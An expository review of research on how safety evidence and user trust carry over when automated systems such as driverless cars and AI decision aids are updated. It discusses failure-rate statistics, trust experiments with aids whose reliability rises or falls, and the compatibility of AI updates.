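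Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to use evidence to work out how much to discount an old record. They reject the usual engineering practice of either reusing the record in full or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Based on weather and traffic data, 9% of summer situations are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter, so an assessor might be 90% confident that the car will be no less safe.

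With these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace roughly 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84.4% to only 89.9%. A longer winter record would add little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether summer is no worse than winter. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Updates may be harder to handle, since nobody publishes statistics on the inside of a neural network as they do on the weather.

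### Rare and serious failures

Discounting older experience does not help much with rare but serious failures, such as a lane-keeping system steering into a barrier. A driver who looks at her last 20 uses will almost always see no such failure, whether it happens once in 1,000 uses or once in 500, so a clean record over those uses is weak evidence of which rate is right.

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives such a record at least a 5% chance is approximately 3/n, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, when n is greater than 30.

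If a driver uses her system 60 times a month without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3/60, or 5%, after one month and about 0.4% after a year. To show that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, she would need 3,000 uses without a failure, which would take more than four years. If her car installs a new version every month and she can assume nothing about how the versions are related, the count restarts each time. Even after ten years without a failure, her record for the current version couldn't rule out a failure rate just under 5%.

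Manufacturers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety design for driverless cars, cites a calculation that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The human rate is about one death per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule gives a similar figure. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Under the strict reading of stability, the cars would have to drive all those miles on one version of the software.

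A manufacturer can combine the experience of many cars. If 100,000 cars each used the same version 60 times in a month, a month without failures would give an upper limit of one failure in two million uses. A driver could not collect that much evidence in a lifetime, so after an update she depends on what the manufacturer finds and publishes.

The manufacturer can collect the evidence only by letting people use the new version before it has been shown to be safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged release to limit the risk. A few vehicles operate first, and their safe operation supports each decision to add more.

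The 3/n rule has critics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst should use everything she knows, and that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to a worse decision when she relies on it later. A driver who knew that an update had changed only a dashboard symbol would be foolish to treat the system as one that might fail on 5% of uses. She might switch it off and steer by hand, putting herself at greater risk. The count should restart from zero only when she knows nothing that connects the new version to the old.

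### What can carry over

One way engineers can establish such a connection is to find out which parts of the system an update left unchanged. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes that engineers label each piece of safety evidence with a version number and a list of the inputs that produced it, so that a computer can trace the effects of a change. If engineers replace a component, for example, the old tests of its lifetime no longer apply, and neither does any later analysis that used the results. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives a formal method for the similar task of working out which safety goals the existing evidence can still support.

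An unchanged part of a system can perform worse after another part changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car in which a neural network drove and a separate safety monitor braked when it detected an imminent crash. They then trained the network further without changing the monitor. In some cases the network drove better but the monitor caught a smaller share of its remaining mistakes, and the car as a whole could even become less safe.

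Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the old network makes 100 dangerous mistakes over a given distance and the monitor corrects 90, leaving ten crashes. The retrained network makes only 40 over the same distance, but a larger share are of a kind the monitor cannot detect, so it corrects 25, leaving 15 crashes. An engineer who assumed the monitor would still catch 90% would have predicted four. The simulated network was at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is in real cars.

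Engineers can also run both versions on the same recorded journeys and count the cases in which they behave differently. If the new version fails, either the old version would have failed too or the two behaved differently, so the new failure rate cannot exceed the old failure rate plus the rate at which the versions differ.

Suppose the old version has completed 30,000 bends without a failure, and the two versions then steer identically on 3,000 recorded bends that are typical of its use. By the 3/n rule, the old version fails on at most one bend in 10,000, and the versions differ on at most one in 1,000. Adding these limits gives a maximum failure rate of about 0.11% for the new version before it has steered a real car. Nearly all of that comes from the comparison, so engineers can lower the limit with little effort by comparing the versions on more recordings. *Estimating Risk when Zero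 Events have been Observed* cautions that combining such limits can overstate the risk even more than each does alone, so the true risk may be well below the sum.

But a recording no longer applies once the new version steers differently from the old, because the car would then be in a different place and its camera would see something else. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with safety monitors. If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on her model of the other traffic. Comparison therefore works best for updates that should leave the driving unchanged. When an update is meant to change the driving, the comparison shows where the versions differ, but people still have to judge which is right.

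Developers can also restrict an update so that it can hardly make the system worse. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent dangerous failures, the new system will fail only where the old one would have failed. In a 2022 paper, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement because it holds however good the old system was. The old record then applies almost completely to the new system. Some doubt remains because a monitor that brakes unnecessarily could cause a rear-end collision.

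They contrast this with a new version that developers have built from scratch by better methods. In that case, the assessor knows only that systems built the new way are usually better than systems built the old way. Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that knowledge, further failure-free use of the old system can lower her confidence in the new one. In one example, this starts after about 500 million failure-free uses. By then the old system has proved exceptionally reliable, and a typical system built the new way might not match it.

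Terrosi and colleagues note that established practice is to change safety-critical systems as little as possible and to document each change. This is harder with machine learning, because developers retrain learning systems often and retraining produces no list of changes that an engineer could check.

When the connection between versions is unclear, the driver may still learn something from the company's record. If the company has sent out twelve updates and none has caused trouble, the stable process might be the way it develops and tests its software. Littlewood and colleagues describe statistical models that treat a developer's systems as separate results of one development process. They warn that this comparison requires the systems to be similar enough, which is hard to demonstrate for software.

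Such a record also grows slowly, because each update counts only once, however many times the driver uses it. Twelve harmless updates are too few for the 3/n rule, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 22% on the probability that the next update will be harmful. Even this limit assumes she would have noticed a harmful update before the next one replaced it.

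## Experiments in which reliability rises or falls

A driver who judges her lane-keeping system by its whole record will be slow to notice that it has got worse. Researchers have tested how closely people's trust follows such changes by giving them a machine whose reliability rises or falls while they use it. Nearly all of these experiments change only how often the machine succeeds.

### An aid that improves or gets worse

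Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, compared rising and falling reliability in an online experiment. Their 98 participants played geologists who judged soil by its colour. On each trial, an automated aid first recommended an answer, blue or orange. A picture of blue and orange squares then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant decided which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the colours split the picture 51 to 49.

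Participants practised alone for 25 trials and then did six blocks of 50 trials with the aid. For 53 of them, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block, no better than chance, and its reliability rose by 10 points per block until it reached 100%. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. Before each block, participants read that they were moving to a new location, and they knew that local conditions could affect the aid's accuracy. They never learned whether their own answers or the aid's were correct. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

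Rittenberg and colleagues expected trust to follow reliability in both groups. In the group whose aid became less reliable, trust rose slightly during the perfect first block and then declined after a delay. Trust also declined in the group whose aid became more reliable, and it did not grow even in the last block, when the aid was perfect.

People whose aid improved may have dismissed it early on and ignored it afterwards, noticed the improvement but still distrusted the aid, or not noticed the improvement at all. Rittenberg and colleagues are cautious about the last explanation because trust in the worsening aid did fall as the aid got worse. That is a weak reason for doubt, since people who simply lost patience over 300 similar trials would also have trusted the aid less and less.

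The improvement was hard to see because, without feedback, a participant could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with her. Suppose she would be right about 70% of the pictures by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. An aid that guesses at random will agree with her on 50% of the pictures. A perfect aid will agree with her on only 70%, because it contradicts her whenever she is wrong. The aid's reliability has risen by 50 percentage points, but its agreement with her has risen by only 20, and it still seems to her to be wrong about 30% of the pictures.

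This may help explain why trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability. If that confidence was justified, they had a better standard to judge the aid by. For someone who is right about 90% of the pictures, agreement with the aid would rise from 50% to 90%.

In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Participants' trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, so impatience cannot fully explain the earlier decline. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people can come to trust an improving aid if it is reasonably reliable from the start.

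The new aid was right in 90% of all trials, compared with 75% for the one that started at 50%, so trust may have risen because of its better overall record rather than its better start. The researchers also recruited the new group later instead of assigning people to the two aids at random. In the first block, the new group trusted its aid less than the earlier group had trusted its own, which left more room for trust to rise.

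The new group came to trust the aid more, but its decisions did not improve. Its accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% in every block, even though the aid was perfect in the last three. In those three blocks, participants must therefore have rejected correct advice on at least 15% of trials.

### Reliance and accuracy

In the first experiment, participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they used its advice even while their trust declined. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tested this in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* by measuring reliance directly. Participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Reliance was the share of disagreements with the aid in which a participant switched to its answer.

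They recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 80 of them, 40 for each direction of change. They excluded people whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, assuming these people were not paying attention.

Trust did not change significantly in either group. Reliance tended to rise by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and to fall by about 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Over the whole experiment, reliance changed by about 10 to 15 points, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

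Holland and colleagues conclude that people can adjust their reliance without adjusting their trust. But their measure of reliance could produce a small effect like this even if nobody noticed a change in the aid. A participant who is right 70% of the time will be wrong in 30% of her disagreements with a coin-toss aid and in all of her disagreements with a perfect one. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and more willing to give them up. If she switches to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements when she is right and 50% when she is wrong, her measured reliance will rise from 43% with the coin-toss aid to 50% with the perfect one, even if she hasn't noticed any difference between them.

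Final accuracy is even weaker evidence that people adjusted. It followed the aid's reliability closely, but it would have done so even if people had never changed their behaviour. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and switches in half of all disagreements would be right on about 60% of pictures with the coin-toss aid and 85% with the perfect one.

### Does feedback help?

Participants might have done better if they had known when the aid was wrong. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) therefore ran the colour task with another 80 online participants and showed them the correct answer after every trial. The researchers expected trust to rise and fall with the aid's reliability.

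Participants who started with the perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout the experiment than those who started with the coin-toss aid, even though by the end their aid was the less reliable one. Neither group's trust changed significantly over the six blocks. Accuracy again rose and fell with reliability, and more strongly in the group that began with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that an early good impression made people rely on the aid more and watch it less critically.

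The difference in trust between the groups may be less certain than it looks. The published test has 452 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information it uses, but a comparison of two groups totaling 80 people can have at most 78. The analysis appears to have treated each person's ratings from different blocks as if they came from different people.

A single step in reliability is easy to miss, even with feedback. In a block of 50 trials, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about five mistakes, and one that is right 80% of the time makes about ten. If reliability had stayed at 85%, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two blocks about a fifth of the time. The difficulty of noticing a single step could explain a delay in adjusting trust, but not why trust stayed level over the whole experiment as the aid went from about 25 mistakes per block to none,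 or the reverse.

Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, found that participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident. If people in the colour task did the same and then stopped revising their judgement, the first block would have set their trust for the rest of the experiment.

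The results for the colour task are as follows:

| Experiment | Change in the aid's reliability | Feedback | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 50% to 100% | None | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 100% to 50% | None | Fell after a delay |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | 70% to 100% | None | Rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 50% to 100% | None | No significant change |
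| Holland and colleagues | 100% to 50% | None | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | 50% to 100% | Every trial | Lower throughout, no significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | 100% to 50% | Every trial | Higher throughout, no significant change |

Trust fell in Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment but not in the one by Holland and colleagues, and it is unclear why. Holland and colleagues suggest that people saw the advice differently once they had committed to an answer of their own. The samples also differed. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited mostly through a university's psychology participant pool, while Holland and colleagues used paid online workers and excluded 59 of the 139. That left only 40 people in each group, so Holland and colleagues could also have missed a small decline.

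Despite these differences, trust never rose when the aid improved from 50% to 100%. When the aid got worse, trust fell in one experiment and stayed level in two. Level trust would be more dangerous for the driver, because she would trust her system just as much after an update had made it worse.

### When people know that the machine is new

*User Trust Dynamics*, a 2017 paper by Yu, Conway and colleagues, reported a much more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. In it, 21 people checked drinking glasses in a simulated factory. They could not inspect a glass before deciding whether to pass it or examine it. Instead, a warning light controlled by an automatic quality monitor showed whether the glass was likely to be faulty. After deciding, they saw the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

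Yu and colleagues told participants that each of the four blocks of 30 glasses used a different monitor. The first monitor was always right. The other three were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and came in random order.

By the end of each block, the correlation between average trust and the monitor's accuracy was 0.9996. We can't infer much about any one person from a correlation between four averages, but the differences in trust between the monitors were also statistically significant. Trust in the perfect monitor settled after 13 trials, and trust in the others after 20 to 26. Once trust had settled, reliance was also associated with it, unlike in Holland and colleagues' experiment.

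Yu and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, as did Holland and Neyedli, so feedback cannot explain why trust followed reliability in only one of the experiments. Being told that the monitor was new may explain the difference, because it gave people a reason to set aside what they had learned about the last one. Trust in each of the three imperfect monitors started at about the same level. In the colour task, by contrast, participants moved to a new place but kept the same aid.

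The experiments also differed in other ways. A monitor's accuracy could drop from 100% to 70% at once, which is easier to notice than a 10-point step. Participants rated their trust immediately after every result and had no impression of the glass to compare with it. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the announcement mattered, because they had no comparison group that saw the same changes without hearing it.

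### The 70% threshold

Rittenberg and colleagues chose 70% as the starting point for their second experiment because Wickens and Dixon had found in 2007 that an aid less than about 70% reliable does not improve its user's performance. Researchers have since used similar thresholds for trust as well as usefulness. Yu and colleagues saw trust decline with the 70% monitor but not with the 80% one, so they placed the threshold for maintaining trust between the two. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues later suggested that trust rises when reliability is above 70% and falls when it is below. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, a summary of Rittenberg and colleagues' study for general readers, also links reliability under 70% to a continuing decline in trust.

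Both thresholds must vary with the task and the user. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who is right 60% of the time alone, but someone who is right 90% of the time would do worse by always following it. Rittenberg and colleagues also expect the figure to depend on the application. For example, a lane-keeping system with 70% reliability would be useless to the driver if it failed on three bends in ten.

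Whether trust rises or falls also depends on where it starts. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about 0.6, on a scale from each participant's lowest rating (0) to her highest (1). In the Beta model, if a failure weighs twice as much as a success, a person who starts at 0.6 will lose trust in a machine that is right less than 75% of the time and gain trust in one that is right more often. This dividing line is the midpoint of the range that Yu and colleagues propose, although other weights would move it. For someone who starts at 0.8, perhaps because she has read the advertisement, the line is 89%. The apparent threshold may therefore reflect what people expected of the machine at the start.

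### Robots that take wrong turns

Judging coloured squares involves little risk and no competing task. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) describes a more demanding experiment. Participants took a real robot through a slalom course as fast as they could while doing other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or drive it themselves with some help from its safety system. The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at certain points, so its reliability dropped for part of the run.

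These drops affected participants' trust and how often and when they switched between the two modes, but their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If this is common, an operator who is driving badly could lose trust in a robot that has not changed, and one who is driving well could keep trusting a robot that has got worse.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* to see how people reacted to the spoken warnings that followed each wrong turn. People took longer to switch away from self-driving mode when reliability dropped near the start of the run than when it dropped later. A model that adds up successes and failures would suggest the opposite, because an early failure has few successes to offset it. New users may have been busy learning the controls, or may have needed to see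 the robot drive well before they could tell that it was driving badly. The evidence is limited, because only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning.

Participants who received more warnings before switching trusted the robot less but spent more of their time in self-driving mode. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people faced with repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and so accepted the easier way of driving. Alternatively, people who stayed in self-driving mode may have heard more warnings because they gave the robot more chances to make mistakes.

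Trust in a robot may recover if its performance does. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), 12 people drove a small robot through a maze four times. The robot appeared to recommend a route, but an experimenter was secretly sending the directions. The directions were good in the first and last runs, but in the two in between they led people the long way round or into a dead end. Average trust fell during the bad runs and recovered in the last one, although several people gave the highest possible rating after the first run and nobody did after the last.

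With so few people, the fall in trust was not statistically significant, so the recovery is only suggestive. The recovery is compatible with the colour experiments, in which people's trust in an aid that had been poor from the start did not grow. The people in the maze had seen the robot perform well before it failed, so they had reason to think it could perform well again.

Participants also seldom rejected the robot's advice. They disregarded 38 of 514 directions, or about 7%, even though the mazes were simple enough to solve without help. When the dead-end run came right after the first good run, all but one participant followed the robot into the dead end.

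A good record may also make people less watchful. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) reports a driving-simulator experiment with automated driving that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. Higher reliability increased trust but reduced situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around her. A driver who pays less attention to the road is also less likely to notice when her system starts to behave differently.

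Real drivers may be slower to adjust than people in any of these experiments. Yu and colleagues' session took 45 minutes, and in the colour task each level of reliability usually lasted only 50 trials. The driver passes 50 bends in a few days, and her system may work well for a year before it changes. None of these experiments shows how people respond to a change after such a long record.

### Changing how a machine works

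The experiments so far used reliability as a stand-in for all the ways a machine can change. The grid search experiment by Dekarske and colleagues comes closer to testing a change of function because it also varied how the machine worked. Participants searched a grid for 20 seconds alongside a software agent, then estimated how many targets it contained in total, partly from the agent's report.

The agent reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets it found, and its colour identified this capability. Its strategy was to search in rows, wander at random or go straight from target to target. For some participants, the strategy stayed the same for 21 trials while the capability varied. Others spent 21 trials with an agent of one colour, whose capability stayed the same while its strategy repeatedly changed.

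Trust was more stable when only the agent's search strategy varied from trial to trial than when its capability did. Among people who saw the strategy vary, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.22 for agents that reported 20% of their finds, 0.37 for those that reported half and 0.57 for those that reported everything. People therefore seem to have responded more to what the agent delivered than to how it searched.

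The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a change in strategy. Dekarske and colleagues found that strategy and capability overlapped too much to include both in their model, so they used capability alone. Strategy also affected results, because an agent that wandered at random would usually find fewer targets than one that went straight to them. And participants could watch the agent's path on the screen, whereas the driver cannot see how her car finds the lane.

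*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* compared agents that differed in reliability and predictability. When two agents were equally and highly reliable, people trusted the more predictable one much more. When both were unreliable, predictability made no significant difference. An update that made a highly reliable system less predictable could therefore reduce people's trust in it, even if it succeeded as often as before.

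A change of function can also shift where a machine fails, as it might with the driver's bad junction. Yu and colleagues' monitors failed at random, so participants had no pattern to learn. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, 24 people watched a model that in some blocks did better with one letter than with another. They trusted it more on its better letter when it was right 60% of the time, but equally on both letters when it was right 90% of the time. The more reliable model may have made too few mistakes for people to learn where they occurred. People who have not learned where a machine fails are unlikely to notice when an update moves its failures.

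## What happens to users when an update changes a system

A driver who knows that her lane-keeping system loses track of the lane markings at one junction can put her hands on the wheel there and relax elsewhere. Knowing where the system fails can be worth more to her than knowing its overall success rate. An update may fix the problem at the junction but introduce a new one on a bridge where she has stopped paying attention. She may then be in more danger than before, even if the new version fails less often.

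People learn where a machine fails. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that when a system was confidently wrong about one type of input, users trusted it less on that type. As few as five such mistakes lowered trust over many later interactions, so users may keep avoiding a weakness after an update has removed it.

People also use the answers they can check to judge the ones they can't. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, showed 300 people a simulated AI that named shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a cat, and others were obscure or invented. If the AI had just been right about a familiar item, the odds that a participant would accept its answer about the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This is sensible if the AI is about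 equally good at both. But if an update improved its answers on common animals and worsened them on rare ones, users would trust it more on the rare ones, which they could not check.

### How a better system can make a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied teams in which a person decides whether to follow an AI's recommendation. They found that an update could make the AI more accurate but the team's decisions worse. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, describe the drop in decision quality as significant when an update broke people's expectations about which of the AI's recommendations would be right.

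To measure how well an update fits what users already know, Bansal and colleagues introduced the idea of compatibility:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic aid on 100 patients. The old version is right about 80 of them. The new version is right about 88, but wrong about 10 that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
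|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The update's compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%.

Now suppose the doctor has learned exactly which kinds of patient the old version gets wrong. She diagnoses those 20 patients herself, getting 15 right, and accepts the aid's advice on the other 80. Together, she and the aid are right about 95 of the 100 patients.

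After the update, she keeps dividing the work in the same way. The aid is now right about only 70 of the 80 patients she leaves to it, and she is still right about 15 of her 20, so together they diagnose 85 patients correctly. That is ten fewer than before the update, even though the aid alone would now diagnose eight more correctly. She would now do better by accepting all of the aid's recommendations.

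If she learns where the new version fails, she will let it diagnose 88 of every 100 patients and diagnose the other 12 herself. At her usual rate she will get nine of these right, for a total of 97. The update therefore leads to ten fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients while she relearns, and two more per 100 afterwards. If relearning takes 200 patients, she loses 20 correct diagnoses and needs another 1,000 patients to make up for them. If the company releases another incompatible update before then, she may never benefit from the first.

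A less experienced doctor who had accepted all of the old version's advice would benefit from the update at once, going from 80 correct diagnoses to 88. An update can therefore do the most harm to the users who have learned the most about a system.

A compatibility of 87.5% is about what chance would produce. If the new version's mistakes had nothing to do with the old one's, it would be right on about 88% of the patients that the old one got right, since that is its accuracy on all patients. An update can therefore disrupt people's habits without any special defect, if it makes mistakes where the old version didn't.

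Bansal and colleagues tested current machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they did not produce compatible updates. Ordinary training aims to reduce the total number of errors, and it makes no difference to that total whether an error is old or new. They therefore proposed a training objective that penalises new errors. In simplified form, the developer minimises:

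ordinary error + λ × new error

Here, "new error" means the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and λ sets the size of the penalty for them. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ makes the new version more compatible with the old one, but usually somewhat less accurate.

Suppose this method gives the doctor a version that diagnoses 84 patients correctly, including all of the original 80. If she keeps her old habits, the team still diagnoses 95 correctly. Once she learns that she can leave four more patients to the aid, the total rises to 96. She could eventually reach 97 with the more accurate version, but only after a period in which more patients get a wrong diagnosis. For a doctor who will use the aid for many years and relearns quickly, the more accurate version may still be the better choice.

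The compatibility score leaves out some things that matter to her. It would be the same whether the ten new errors all concerned patients with one condition or were scattered among all kinds of patient. If they all concerned one condition, she could learn to watch for them, though patients with that condition would bear all the harm until she did. If they were scattered, she would have no pattern to learn. The score also gives a new error on a routine case the same weight as one that kills a patient.

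### Can people tell whether an update helped?

The doctor could avoid the loss by refusing a harmful update, if she could recognise one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can recognise such updates in interactive reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and penalties which action to take in each situation, and the rule it learns is its policy. In the interactive kind, people also correct the program's actions, which changes its policy.

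The 280 participants watched a software agent move through a grid. It earned four points for collecting a blue ball and two for a green one. It lost two points for a red ball, three for entering lava and a tenth of a point for every step. Participants marked the moves they disagreed with and gave the ones they preferred. From a set of policies the researchers had already trained, the computer then proposed the one that best matched the corrections. Each participant did this five times.

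One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them, after a warning that updates could make the agent worse. The groups differed in the grid they saw:

- the same grid on which they had just corrected the agent;
- a grid drawn at random from a set of 18;
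- a grid on which the two policies' scores differed the most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.

In the group that received only a notice, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid where the participant had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score across all 18 grids. Some updates therefore helped on the grid the participant was looking at but made the agent worse on others.

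Updates that made the agent worse across the 18 grids were hard to catch. After these updates, people who had watched the agent on the same grid chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. With the salient contrast, people chose it 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Participants may also have generalized too far from the evidence they saw. Someone who sees the new policy do better on her grid has a reason to accept it, and her only mistake is to assume that the other grids are similar. A driver makes the same mistake if she complains about how her car handles one junction, tests the update there and concludes that the whole system has improved.

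The same-grid demonstration did have an advantage when people judged whether the agent had improved on that particular grid. For updates that helped, people who saw it were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient contrast. They also agreed more strongly that it showed how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 versus 4.55 on a seven-point scale). A company that chose demonstrations by asking users how clearly each one showed the effect of their feedback could therefore pick one that is worse at exposing harmful updates.

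At the end, each participant could earn a bonus by either playing or letting the agent play. People who had seen the salient contrasts let the agent play most often, although only the difference from the random-grid group was clearly significant. The salient-contrasts group was also the only one in which people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. The demonstrations seem to have increased this group's reliance on the agent and helped them match it to the agent's ability.

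This method would be difficult to use on many real systems. Solomon and colleagues needed a scoring rule and both policies' scores on many grids to find the most revealing one. A carmaker could do something similar with recorded journeys, since nearly everyone agrees that a car should stay in its lane. Users of a chatbot disagree about what a good answer is, so the same contrast may look like a decline to one user and an improvement to another. A company would also have a commercial reason to show cases where its new version does better.

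An earlier experiment also found that people's trust did not follow the effects of updates. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people used a system that detected objects in images, and some of them corrected its output. The system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over several rounds, but this had no significant effect on trust. People who gave corrections trusted the system less than those who did not, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

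Among the people who gave corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system was updating properly than those who saw no change. Those who saw it fall did not differ significantly from either group. With only about 26 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results show no sign that the decline made people less convinced that the system was updating properly.

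Giving corrections lowered people's trust, yet Solomon and colleagues' participants readily accepted the updates that their corrections produced. The same person could react in both ways, because correcting a system draws her attention to its mistakes but also gives her a reason to expect that the next version will be better.

### Notices and new explanations

Many updates come with only a message that the system has changed, and no demonstration. The second part of Pareek and colleagues' experiment shows how much effect such a message can have. Their AI was right about 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, one group saw no message. In the other groups, the AI apologised, denied fault, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been upgraded.

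All the groups then worked with an equally accurate AI, but trust ended about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale among people told of an upgrade than among those given no message, for both shapes and animals. It was also higher than it had been before the AI started making mistakes. One participant who had seen the upgrade message explained, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." The promise worked no better than no message, perhaps because people doubted that a machine could keep a promise.

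The assumption was correct, because accuracy did recover. No group saw an announcement followed by more bad answers, so the experiment cannot show how long the extra trust would have lasted if the upgrade had failed. The message was also warmer than a typical update notice. It acknowledged that people had lost trust in the AI and ended with the hope that they could trust it again.

In Yu and colleagues' glass-checking experiment, being told of a change may have encouraged people to start afresh, whereas in Pareek and colleagues' experiment it led them to expect something better. The wording could explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues told people only that the monitor was different, while Pareek and colleagues' upgrade message described a technical improvement. If so, a driver would be better off being told that her car's lane detection has changed than that it has improved.

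An update can also change the reasons a system gives for its advice. Wang and Yin studied this in three online experiments. Participants judged 15 cases with an AI's help, learned that the AI was being updated, and then judged 15 more. For each recommendation, the AI named the two features that counted most. After the update, one group saw the features the old version would have named, a second usually saw one of them replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. All three groups received the same recommendations.

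In the first experiment, 361 people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other two, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. In one loan experiment, the explanations changed from features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as the borrower's income. In the other, the order was reversed.

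Participants could notice that the explanations had changed, especially if they had understood the old version well. But Wang and Yin found no reliable effect of these changes in any experiment on how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. The trust people reported did shift in the loan experiments. When both features changed, it rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation if the new explanations made more sense and fell by about a fifth if they made less.

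The uncertainty ranges for these two shifts narrowly include zero. The evidence is stronger for people who had understood the old version, whose trust moved by about half a standard deviation in each direction. A doctor might therefore say in a survey that she trusts her updated aid less but still accept its advice as often as before.

Participants who felt the explanations had changed more also tended to believe the AI had become more accurate, although nobody told them whether its answers were right. Wang and Yin suspect that people are used to new versions of products being better, and so treat a bigger change as a bigger improvement. The finding is only a correlation and comes from the minority of participants who had understood the old version, but it fits the reaction to the upgrade message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment.

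That minority was small. Before the update, Wang and Yin asked three multiple-choice questions about how the old version reached its recommendations. In each experiment, fewer than three in ten people answered all of them correctly, even though the researchers had chosen the first 15 cases to repeat just three patterns. The doctor in the compatibility example, who knew exactly where her aid failed, therefore knew far more than most new users would. An incompatible update would harm most of them less than it harmed her, because they would have less knowledge of the old version to lose.

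### AI models that change under the same name

Users often aren't told when an update changes an AI model. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions two cases in which people noticed anyway. Programmers on Reddit discussed whether suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had changed, and users of the companion chatbot Replika protested when updates altered how it talked to them. Because people don't post about changes they miss, such cases can make unannounced changes seem easier to notice than they are.

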